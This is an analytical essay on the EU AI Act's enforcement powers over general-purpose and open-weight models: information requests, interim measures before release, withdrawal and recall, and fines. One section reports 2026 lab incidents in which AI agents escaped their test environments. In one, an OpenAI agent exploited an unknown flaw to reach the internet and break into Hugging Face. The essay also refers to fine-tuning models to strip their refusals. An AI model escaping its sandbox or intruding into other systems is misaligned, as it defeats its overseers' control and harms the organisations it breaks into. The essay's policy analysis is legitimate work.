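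The November questions covered the number of incidents, which of them happened in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports, as the Act requires. Virkkunen said the reports did not give the Commission a complete picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

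Under Article 91, a company can hand over only the information it has. This is a bigger limitation for open-weight models, whose developers may have nothing to report when a downloaded copy causes harm.

By 9 November, every company had answered the August requests and the AI Office was studying the replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations were possible. The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 or opened fining proceedings by early December. On 2 December it sent Google, Apple and Meta requests about apps that generate fake nude images, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender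 violence pushback* (2026).

### Staff, and access to the most advanced models

The AI Office needs staff to check the answers to its questionnaires. Virkkunen said in a 2026 parliamentary reply that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. An October AFP report, carried in The New Indian Express as *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, puts the whole Office at around 125. Neither report explains the difference.

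The size of the safety unit is a better guide than the Office's total staff to how many models the Office can examine. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the unit, more than twice the number Virkkunen gave. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise all general-purpose models. That figure is not comparable with the Office's total staff, which includes people working on innovation and on AI systems.

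If the safety unit had 40 people and 15 companies, the most the drafters expected, had models with systemic risk, the unit would have fewer than three people per company to read Frameworks and Model Reports, follow up incidents and run tests. Open-weight models probably need more testing than most, since a serious evaluation includes trying to fine-tune away the safeguards. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told AFP that the Office needed more resources and technical staff to enforce it quickly and decisively. The Commission can bring in outside experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing, but the safety unit would still have to plan the evaluations and judge the results.

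The Office has also had trouble getting access to the most advanced models. In May 2026, before the Office's powers began, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had by then met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access. Anthropic had given that model, which has strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got permission to test Mythos only after months of negotiation, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026).

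Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a provider that refuses. This power would probably have shortened the talks with Anthropic if the company was merely reluctant. However, the US government had also restricted the spread of Mythos outside the United States, and an EU official told AFP that such a problem could arise again. A fine is a poor way to get access from a company whose government forbids it. If a developer publishes the weights, the Office can avoid this problem by downloading them, but by then anyone else can download them too.

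## Whether the Commission can act before weights are published

The AI Office can download published weights only when everyone else can, so the Commission would have to stop a dangerous release beforehand. Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 has expressly given it the power to do this since August 2026. That power is of little use if the Commission doesn't know a release is planned, and it may not cover a model that its developer has not yet supplied to anyone.

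### The calendar before release

Under Article 52(1), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The Code of Practice, as Zacherl reproduces it, also requires signatories to confirm their Framework through their own internal approvals within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

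The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory can send the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

Suppose a signatory realises on Monday 11 January 2027 that a planned training run will exceed 10^25 operations. It wants to upload the weights on 12 April and takes the full time allowed at every step.

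| Date (2027) | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 11 January | The developer learns that the run will cross the threshold |
| 25 January | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 22 February | Last day to confirm the Framework |
| 1 March | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework |
| 8 March | Earliest release the Code allows if the developer confirmed its Framework on 22 February |
| 12 April | The developer uploads the weights and sends an interim report |
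| 3 May | Last day to send the full Model Report |

The weights are therefore public for three weeks before the full report arrives. The interim report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it used and what would change that conclusion. It can leave out most of the evidence, including the test results, sample outputs, a description of the safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators. The developer should already have the test results on 12 April, because the Code requires the full assessment before release, but the Office may not have seen them.

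The Office had this developer's Framework for six weeks before release. If the developer had released the model on 8 March, the Office would have had it for one week. A developer that already has a confirmed Framework from an earlier model seems to have met both Framework deadlines in advance, so the Office might receive nothing between the notification and the day of release. It would still have the earlier Model Report, in which signatories outline how they intend to develop their models over the following six months.

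None of these steps requires the developer to get the Office's approval or wait for its reply, although some people have proposed adding an approval step. Signatories must describe in their Framework whether and how input from governments influences their decision to proceed, which suggests that a signatory could write that this input has no influence.

The Office gets more time to act if a developer opens an API before publishing the weights. Mistral opened its preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. If the model carries systemic risk and Mistral delayed its full Model Report for as long as permitted, the report was due on 27 October, two days before the weights appeared.

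A signatory in this position must update its assessment before it publishes the weights. But it has five business days to send the Office the updated report, or up to 15 more if it qualifies for the delay, so the Office can also receive the update after the weights are published.

Developers that have not signed the Code have only the notification deadline. After that, they must provide documents when the Commission asks for them.

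### Does the Act apply to an unreleased model?

Two provisions of the AI Act suggest that the Commission's powers don't apply before a model is placed on the market. Under Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on models before that point. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission's powers in Articles 91 to 93 are also limited to providers. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, so on a literal reading an unreleased model has no provider for the Commission to act against.

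The main problem with this reading is Article 52(1), under which the duty to notify can arise before training starts. If the Act did not apply until release, nobody would have to comply with this duty when it falls due. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Commission, in its published answers on general-purpose models, also places other duties at least partly in the development stage. These include documenting training and testing, and mitigating the sources of systemic risk.

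Recital 114 also supports early application. Under it, providers should evaluate their models before first placing them on the market and take measures throughout the model's lifecycle. Under the Commission's guidelines, that lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and signatories to the Code accept that it includes development before release. However, neither a recital nor the guidelines can override an article of the Act.

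One way to reconcile these provisions is to treat the early duties as conditional on release. A developer that put a model on the market would have to show that it had notified on time and tested properly beforehand, while a developer that abandoned the model would have no such obligation. The Commission could then punish failures in the period before release, but only after the model was released. This reading fits the definitions well but makes the notification deadline hard to explain, because the Commission would gain much less from hearing about a model months before release if it could not act until then.

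*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act applies once a company uses a model internally, unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. Pistillo agrees that research and testing before any deployment arguably fall outside the Act. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. If a developer did the same with a model whose weights it planned to publish, Pistillo's interpretation could give the Commission months to act before publication.

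That argument is harder to apply to foreign developers. It relies partly on a provision about AI systems that a company supplies for its own use in the Union, and a developer in Hangzhou may use its model only in China. Pistillo also considers whether it would be enough for staff in the EU to receive the output of a system running abroad. He presents all this as an open question, and the Commission's guidelines count internal use only in narrower cases.

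The Commission's position is probably strongest when it questions a developer that has already notified it of a model. That developer has said its model will be subject to the Act, and would find it awkward to claim a few weeks later that the Act does not yet apply. Demanding access to the unreleased model under Article 92 would be harder to defend, and prohibiting its release would be the hardest.

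### The dispute over models that escaped from tests

The question became a practical one in the summer of 2026. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that during an internal test in July, an OpenAI agent used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems after a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet.

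Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the lab incidents had raised doubts about the AI Act's reach. According to Bot Mutiny, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He said its drafters had never envisaged rogue agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

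An anonymous Commission official partly disagreed. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official told Euronews, adding that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The text of the Act gives the Commission some support because, as Hardwareluxx points out, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This sounds like something a company does deliberately, so an accidental break-in fits the definition poorly.

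The Commission has a better argument if the models were already on the market, since Article 2(8) exempts only activity before that point. The Next Web reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, it was Sol's provider and had a duty to mitigate the model's systemic risks, including during further tests. This argument would not apply to a model that OpenAI had never released.

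The Commission has collected information without settling the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both told it about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both have also signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. For a serious cybersecurity breach, they must send the first report within five days of learning that their model was involved.

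The Commission's questions about security were also broad. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that they included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. A company that already has a model on the market can hardly refuse to answer by citing research on another model.

For open weights, the official's concession matters more than the disagreement. A model that stays inside its developer's laboratory until its weights are uploaded has not escaped and has had no effect on the EU market. On the official's account, the Commission would not enforce the Act against it during testing, however dangerous the planned release. The virus comparison would fit theft better, because stolen weights could spread in the EU without the developer deciding to release them.

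An anonymous official's remark about hacking incidents does not bind the Commission, which might take a different view of a model due for release the following week. The Commission had already adopted a rule in July that seems to assume it can intervene before release.

### The power to order interim measures

Article 5(3) allows the European Commission to order interim measures against the provider of a general-purpose AI model before opening proceedings that may end in a fine. These measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must act by formal decision, and three conditions apply:

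- the matter is urgent;
- the urgency comes from a risk of serious damage to health, to safety requirements or to another public interest that the Act covers;
- there is a prima facie finding that someone has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before the Commission has fully investigated.

Therefore, neither a dangerous model nor a missed deadline is enough on its own. If a developer had complied with all its duties and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would need to find an apparent breach, most likely of the duty to mitigate systemic risks. A developer that notified the Commission a month late would have broken a rule, but the delay would not show that its model could cause serious damage.

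Interim measures in competition cases require the damage to be irreparable, but this power does not. The paragraph also sets no limit on how long an order can last. It gives preventing release only as an example, so the Commission could presumably order something milder, such as keeping the weights private while an API stays open, or delaying the upload until outside evaluators have finished.

"Making available" includes every supply of a model on the EU market, not just the first, so the Commission could order a developer that already offers a model through an API not to release the weights for download. This is probably the safest use of Article 5(3), since the developer is already a provider and the research exclusion no longer covers the model. A developer that has not supplied the model to anyone can argue that it is not yet a provider and that the Act does not yet apply. The example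 in Article 5(3) suggests that the Commission would reject this argument, but Article 5(3) is part of an implementing regulation, which cannot change the scope of the Act. The courts would have to decide whether Article 5(3) has a sound legal basis.

The draft regulation, on which the Commission invited comments from 12 March to 9 April 2026, already included interim measures (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, asked the Commission to delete these measures. It argued that the Act and the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation allow them only for AI systems, and that stopping a model could disrupt many products built on it. It also said the measures could be technically unworkable, "especially for open-source models".

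That last objection is much weaker before the weights are published. A developer can easily comply with an order not to upload a model, but nobody can recall every copy once it has been downloaded. The worry about other companies' products is also weaker before release, because few if any of those products can depend on the model yet.

CCIA Europe also objected that the draft gave providers no right to be heard before an order. If the Commission kept the power, the association wanted the draft to include the hearing rights in Article 18(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation and to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. Article 18(3) would not guarantee providers a hearing before an order, because it lets an authority act first in urgent cases and hear the company afterwards. Even a later hearing would be valuable to a developer whose release the Commission had stopped.

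The Future of Life Institute wanted a broader power. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed interim measures because harm from a model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it. He asked the Commission to confirm that the measures also apply to models already on the market, and to allow them after proceedings have begun. He called it arbitrary to restrict them to the period before proceedings.

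The Commission adopted none of these changes to the paragraph, although it raised the minimum time for answering preliminary findings from 14 days to 21. The restriction that Uuk criticised, which allows the Commission to order interim measures only before it opens proceedings, could give it a reason to delay opening them while a release is still possible. The regulation does not specify whether an existing order stays in force once proceedings begin.

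### A signatory that has notified

The developer in the earlier example plans to upload its weights on 12 April 2027. By 1 March the Commission has the model's estimated compute, the developer's risk tiers and the safeguards for each tier. It may not know what the model can do, or even that the developer intends to publish the weights, because the notification is about compute and the Framework covers all the developer's models.

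The Commission could send the developer a request, allow two weeks for a reply and then test the model for the Code's usual 20 business days. This would take until 12 April, even without counting the Easter holidays. If the Commission suspected a systemic risk, it could save two weeks by testing immediately. Either plan requires a finished model, a developer that grants access at once and testers who are free to start.

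The Commission has not worked that quickly so far. The AI Office was still studying the answers to its first requests for information eleven weeks after sending them. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies, which should help it work faster.

The Commission would also struggle to find an apparent breach by a developer that had met every deadline. Its best evidence would be a conflict between the developer's test results and the developer's own Framework. If an internal test showed that the model exceeded the Framework's limit after fine-tuning removed its refusals, and the developer still planned to publish the weights, the Commission would have evidence of both danger and a breach. It could then probably draft an order within days.

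But the Commission would have to learn of that result before 12 April. The developer does not have to volunteer the result, and the interim report can omit it. In practice, a company that told the Commission about its hacking incidents before the public knew would probably answer a direct question about its test results. The Commission might then persuade the company to postpone the upload without issuing an order.

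### A non-signatory that stays silent

Another developer might not sign the Code and might train a model above the threshold without telling the Commission. It would have no Framework or Model Report to send, and the Commission would have to learn about the model from the press, the company's announcements or an insider.

The most useful source would be an employee, who could use the AI Office's whistleblower tool to reveal the training compute, test results and planned release date. The Scientific Panel could send a qualified alert, but its members could not test an unreleased model, and the Office could take two weeks to process the alert. Companies that build on other developers' models can also complain, though few would have reason to before release.

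Without information from an insider, the Commission would find it hard to meet the conditions for interim measures. Failing to notify is a clear breach if the model's training compute is above the threshold, but outsiders can usually estimate that compute only roughly, as with Mistral's Large 4. Even a precise figure would not show that the model was likely to cause serious damage.

The Commission could request the missing information. But it would probably send a second request before imposing a fine, and a developer could publish the weights before the second deadline. Ignoring a request might count as the apparent breach, at least if the Act already applied, but the Commission would still need evidence of danger.

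If the developer has published an earlier model, the Office can get some of that evidence itself. It can download the older model's weights, fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, and estimate how much more capable the new model is. If the older model almost met a serious danger threshold, this evidence would be a reasonable basis for urgent questions, but it would be weak as the only basis for an order against a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

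### A surprise upload from abroad

A company in China or the United States with no office in the EU could upload the weights of a powerful model to a public repository without warning. If it had not notified the Commission, the Commission would learn of the model at the same time as the public.

The legal position is much simpler once the weights are published. If the company has supplied the EU market in the course of its business, it is a provider and can no longer rely on the research exclusion. If its model is above the threshold, it has also failed to notify. The Office can download the weights and begin testing them the same day.

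An order issued after the weights are uploaded would come too late to prevent them from being copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, anyone can download it in a little over two hours, and smaller models in minutes. To prevent even the first copy, the Commission would have to notice the upload, assess the danger, find an apparent breach and adopt a formal decision within that time.

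Article 5(3) also allows orders only against the provider, so the Commission could not use it to make the repository take the model down. The Commission could not use it against a developer that had validly ruled out distribution in the EU either, even though people there could still get the weights from someone who ignored the restriction.

The Commission might have more warning of a company's later models. Once a company has one model on the EU market, the AI Office can request information about that model and ask what the company plans to release next. The company could reply that the Act does not yet apply to the next model because it is still in development.

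## Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal and recall after publication

Once a commercial developer has published a model's weights in the EU, it can no longer argue that the AI Act does not yet apply to the model. The Commission can then use Article 93 to ask the provider to improve its compliance, add safeguards or remove the model from the market, and can fine a provider that ignores the request. However, Article 93 applies only to the provider, which by then controls only some of the copies.

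### What the Commission can request

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text as of July 2026, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54 (point (a));
- mitigate a systemic risk at EU level, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it (point (b));
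- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it (point (c)).

Publishing the weights hardly weakens point (a), because a developer can still write missing documentation, adopt a copyright policy or publish a training summary afterwards. The Commission can also use point (a) to make a foreign developer appoint a representative in the EU, who could then receive later requests from officials.

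Point (a) omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a developer published such a model without adversarial testing, the Commission could fine the developer for breaching Article 55 but could not use point (a) to request the missing tests. It would have to evaluate the model itself and then, if the results were worrying enough, request mitigation under point (b). The legislators may have wanted officials to test a model before arguing with its developer about adequate mitigation, though that would not explain why point (a) also omits the duty to report serious incidents, since a missing report is a simpler matter.

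Point (b) requires an evaluation under Article 92. If a university found that a published model could help someone make a biological weapon, the Commission could not request mitigation under point (b) on that evidence alone. It would first have to run or commission its own evaluation, and informal tests on a downloaded copy might not count. The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation by early December 2026, so it has probably not yet been able to use point (b).

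### Whether withdrawal needs an evaluation first

Point (c) has no trigger of its own, and lawyers can read this in at least three ways.

On the broadest reading, the Commission can request withdrawal whenever it is necessary and appropriate. The legislators included a condition in point (b) but not in point (c), which suggests that the omission was deliberate. Point (c) is not limited to systemic risk either, so the Commission could in theory request the withdrawal of an ordinary model whose provider refuses to publish a training summary. But it would struggle to show that withdrawal was necessary if a fine would have had the same effect.

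A narrower reading treats withdrawal as the last step in a sequence. Mondaq describes one in which the AI Office requests information, evaluates the model if the answers are insufficient, requires corrective measures, and restricts the model's availability only in serious cases. This describes how enforcement would normally proceed and does not claim that each step is legally required before the next. Still, there is a good argument for such a requirement, because it would be odd if the Commission needed a formal evaluation to request an extra safeguard but not to request the removal of the whole model.

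Point (c) can also be read as a list of drastic remedies for the problems in points (a) and (b). To use point (c), the Commission would then need either a breach of Article 53 or 54 or a worrying evaluation. This would explain why point (c) has no trigger of its own, but the text does not link the points.

The broad reading fits the wording best. In practice, the choice may matter only in an emergency, because the Commission would otherwise struggle to show that a withdrawal was necessary without testing the model or considering milder measures. If a dangerous model were spreading quickly, the broad reading would let the Commission act on other evidence. Under the narrow reading, it would have to finish an evaluation first or rely on interim measures, which require an apparent breach.

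### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, but the provider cannot insist on one. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider can use the dialogue to offer commitments to mitigate that risk. The Commission can then make these commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action, but such a decision is not available for models without systemic risk.

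Commitments may be more useful than withdrawal for an open-weight developer because they can cover future conduct. For example, a developer could promise to offer its next model only through a monitored API for six months, and to let outside evaluators fine-tune it before anyone uploads the weights. Article 93 requires commitments to address "a systemic risk at Union level" but does not limit them to the model that prompted the dialogue, so a promise about a successor could arguably qualify.

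Closing proceedings in return for commitments would give the developer some certainty, but the Commission would give up its grounds for action. Under Article 6(2) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can reopen fining proceedings that it has closed if the provider breaks its commitments, if the provider's information was incomplete or misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The last condition suits published weights well, because someone could discover a way to make existing copies much more dangerous even if the developer had kept all its commitments.

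The Commission can also reopen proceedings if measures prove ineffective. The regulation refers here to measures requested under Article 93(3), but that paragraph covers only commitments, so the drafters probably meant Article 93(1).

### What it means to withdraw or recall a model

Article 93 of the Act applies the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" to models, but the Act defines them only for AI systems. Under Article 3, withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure aiming to have a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled once deployers have it.

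If the same definitions applied to models, withdrawal would mean stopping further supply, and recall would mean dealing with copies that people already have. Withdrawal makes reasonable sense for weights, since a provider can delete its download links. Recall does not make sense for them, because a user who sends back a file can keep a copy, and ordinary weights contain no switch that lets the developer disable them remotely.

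Both definitions concern what a measure aims to achieve, so a provider could perhaps comply with a recall by asking everyone to delete their copies, even if few did. The definition of recall also mentions only deployers, a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If the same limit applied to models, a recall would not cover a hobbyist's copy.

Withdrawal also applies only to the EU market, so a provider could argue that it has complied once it blocks downloads from the EU. People in the EU could still get the weights through a foreign server or from anyone who had already downloaded them.

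A hosted model is much easier to withdraw than an open-weight one, as an American case shows. In June 2026, three days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and Claude Mythos 5 (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a classifier to block the jailbreak that had worried the government, and made Fable available worldwide again on 1 July. Anthropic could do this because it was the models' only supplier.

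Microsoft released WizardLM 2 on Hugging Face in 2024 and promptly deleted it because the company had not tested it for toxicity. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) reports that people had already downloaded the model and shared it again. They still had permission to do so because Microsoft had used the Apache licence, a common open-source licence that a developer cannot revoke.

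### A withdrawal ten days after release

Suppose a company publishes a trillion-parameter model with systemic risk under the MIT licence, on its own website and on Hugging Face. The licence lets people modify and share the model freely. Ten days later, the Commission asks the company to withdraw and recall it.

Even this timetable is optimistic. Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which normally include at least ten working days (two weeks) to comment before an authority acts. To keep to the timetable, the Commission would have to rely on the exception for urgent cases. It would also have had little time to evaluate the model, so the request would probably depend on the broad reading of point (c).

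The company can immediately delete the files from its own website, close its API and stop distributing updates. It also controls its Hugging Face account, so it can delete the model's repository there. If it cooperates, the official sources disappear within hours.

If the company refuses, the Commission cannot use Article 93 to make Hugging Face delete the repository, because Hugging Face is not the model's provider. It is also not a "distributor" under the Act, which defines that term only for AI systems. Article 2 likewise lists importers and distributors of AI systems but not of models.

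The Digital Services Act does not fill this gap. Its Article 9 covers orders to remove specific illegal content, but national courts or authorities issue those orders, and another law must give them the power to do so. The AI Act's chapter on models does not give national authorities that power, because only the Commission can enforce that chapter under Article 88, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu.

The Commission can still notify Hugging Face that it considers the files illegal. A host that knows about illegal content and does not act quickly can lose its protection from liability under the Digital Services Act, so Hugging Face would have a good reason to remove the files. But it could dispute whether weights become illegal content just because the Commission has asked their provider to withdraw them, and no court appears to have decided this question.

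The Commission's position would be stronger if the company had published a finished chatbot app rather than only model weights. *Article 74* of the AI Act applies the Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems and does not mention models. Under recital 97, a set of weights is not a system until someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the AI Office the powers in Article 14(4) of the Market Surveillance Regulation over the systems it supervises. If nothing else would remove a serious risk, an authority can use those powers to require a website to remove content about a product or display a warning. If the website does not comply, the authority can require other online services to restrict access to it.

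### Mirrors, file-sharing and modified versions

By the tenth day, other people have probably uploaded the weights to their own accounts and to other sites. They did not develop the model, so they are not its providers and Article 93 does not cover them. The company cannot revoke their permission to share the weights, because the MIT licence has no revocation clause.

Each host would need its own notice. The Digital Services Act prohibits any general obligation on hosts to monitor what users upload, so the authorities could not make Hugging Face check every new file for the withdrawn weights. The platform could choose to look for exact copies by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. However, people routinely convert weights to a different number format to make models smaller, which changes the hash.

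Withdrawing weights from file-sharing networks is even harder. In a BitTorrent network, users send pieces of the file directly to each other, so an authority may have no hosting company to contact. The transfers can continue even if a website that lists the download disappears.

People who fine-tune a model usually do not become providers, so the original developer remains the only provider but has no control over the modified versions. A request to withdraw the original can therefore do little about them. If someone did enough training to become a provider, the Commission could send them a request too, but it would have to justify that request separately.

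### Hosted services and copies on users' machines

Some cloud companies download a model's open weights and sell access to the model through an API. Supplying the model to customers in the EU counts as making it available on the market, but it does not turn the cloud company into the model's provider. The Commission can therefore send a withdrawal request to the developer, who does not control the service, but not to the cloud company that runs it.

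If the cloud company turns the model into its own chatbot, it becomes the provider of an AI system. If a national authority finds that the system presents a risk and breaches the Act, it can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. For now, a breach may be hard to find, because most chatbots are not high-risk systems and the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act does not appear to make a system unlawful just because the Commission has asked for the model inside it to be withdrawn.

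Hosted services matter most for very large models. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model's weights take up 500 gigabytes and need seven Nvidia H100 chips to hold them. Few people have that at home, so pressure on hosting companies could cut off most casual users. It would limit access to a 20-billion-parameter model much less, because at the same compression the weights take up 10 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming computer.

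No EU authority can use the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models to make users delete their own copies of the weights. If a business uses the weights in an AI system, a national authority may be able to order the business to take the system out of service. A private user has few duties under the Act, and the police would normally need evidence of some other offence before they could seize the user's computer.

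In a study of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, Perez found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of cases. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figure is only a rough guide. Where a stop would have been possible, either the legal authority or the technical capacity to stop the system was missing. The Commission has neither the authority nor the capacity to stop a copy of a model on a private computer.

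### Who supervises systems built on the weights

A withdrawal request covers the model, but officials may also want to act against products that use it. The Digital Omnibus divided responsibility for these products between the AI Office and national authorities. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the division works like this:

| AI system using the model | Supervisor |
| --- | --- |
| The model developer's own chatbot | AI Office |
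| An app from another company in the developer's group | AI Office |
| A feature of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| An unrelated company's app built on the released weights | National authority |
| The developer's own system for critical infrastructure | National authority |
| The developer's own system for a medical device | National authority |

National authorities also remain responsible for the developer's systems for the administration of justice and for some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

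National authorities supervise most apps that companies unrelated to the model's developer build on open or closed models. If a closed model is withdrawn, its developer can disable these apps by cutting off access to the model. Apps that run on their own copies of an open model's weights keep working after a withdrawal, so authorities in up to 27 countries may have to deal with them one by one.

If one of these authorities cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. In the meantime, the authority can test downloaded weights itself, but it cannot see the developer's internal records.

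When a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this division of authority complicates jurisdiction over AI agents and could delay intervention. This concern probably applies even more to agents built on open weights, since the model's developer cannot switch them off while the authorities decide who should act.

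### What a measure can still achieve

A withdrawal can at least stop the developer from releasing improvements to the model. A withdrawal request would probably cover updated weights from the same pre-training run, which the Commission regards as the same model. Users would keep the old version, but the developer would not provide one with better coding ability or better software tools. A successor from a new pre-training run would need a separate request.

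Stopping all updates could also make things worse by keeping users on the original model when the developer has a version with the dangerous material filtered out of its training data. The Commission could instead ask the developer to replace the original, or to restrict only updates that add capabilities. Law-abiding users might switch to the safer version, but someone who wanted the dangerous capabilities would not.

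The developer could also change the licence, but this would normally affect only people who download the model afterwards. Gagnon and colleagues propose "Modifiable" licences, which would let developers add restrictions or revoke permission later. The developer would have to act in good faith, apply the change to everyone and give users time to comply (30 days in their example). Anyone who had redistributed the model would have to pass on notice of the change.

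Such a clause would give a developer a licence term to enforce after a withdrawal request. The developer might lose the open-source label, but the exemptions that come with it do not extend to models with systemic risk. The developer would still have to find the people who ignored the notice. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that Chinese groups used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Gagnon and colleagues also accept that changing the licence files alone would probably not reach every downstream user.

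If the developer kept a list of verified users who downloaded the weights, it can warn them of the danger and offer a replacement directly. Without a list, it has to rely on public announcements. The list would not include people who got the weights from a mirror.

The developer can help downstream users by publishing filters, test results and instructions for detecting misuse, and could give security teams examples of attacks the model tends to produce. These measures may be more effective than a recall because they reduce the harm existing copies can cause. They fit most easily under point (b), so the Commission would need a completed evaluation before it could demand them. A developer might still offer them in a structured dialogue.

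A withdrawal would probably have its greatest effect on law-abiding companies in the EU. Banks and hospitals would hesitate to use a model that the Commission had declared too risky, and cloud companies might drop it to keep those customers. This would reduce accidents and casual misuse, but the people most willing to misuse the model would be unlikely to give it up. A withdrawal could also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face's security team, which turned to an open Z.ai model after the July 2026 break-in. If the Commission had withdrawn that model beforehand, a cautious security team might have stopped using it while attackers kept their copies.

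## Fines and enforcement against developers outside the Union

If a provider ignores a request to withdraw its model, the Commission's remaining sanction is a fine. That is a serious threat to a company with customers or property in the EU. But many of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026 come from China, and some of their developers may have few seizable assets in the EU.

### What the Commission can fine

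The European Commission's *Article 101* reproduces the official text as of 27 July 2026. The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the Act's rules for models;
- fails to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
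- refuses access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The maximum fine for all four is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. He may have taken it from Article 99(5), which, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the outside bodies that assess AI systems.

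For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, his version would put the maximum fine for refusing to provide information at €100 million instead of €300 million. It would also give a provider that had broken the rules a reason to hide the evidence, since the maximum fine for withholding it would be a third of the maximum for the breach.

The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, so it would struggle to impose a fine merely because copies of a model survive a recall. A developer could argue that it had done everything possible if it had deleted its own files, warned users and offered a replacement, but not if it had left its download page online.

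When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate. Duration is hard to measure for published weights, and Article 101 does not settle how to do it. If a developer uploads a model without adequate safeguards and deletes the files a month later, it could argue that the infringement lasted a month. The Commission could reply that the risk continues as long as people use copies of the model.

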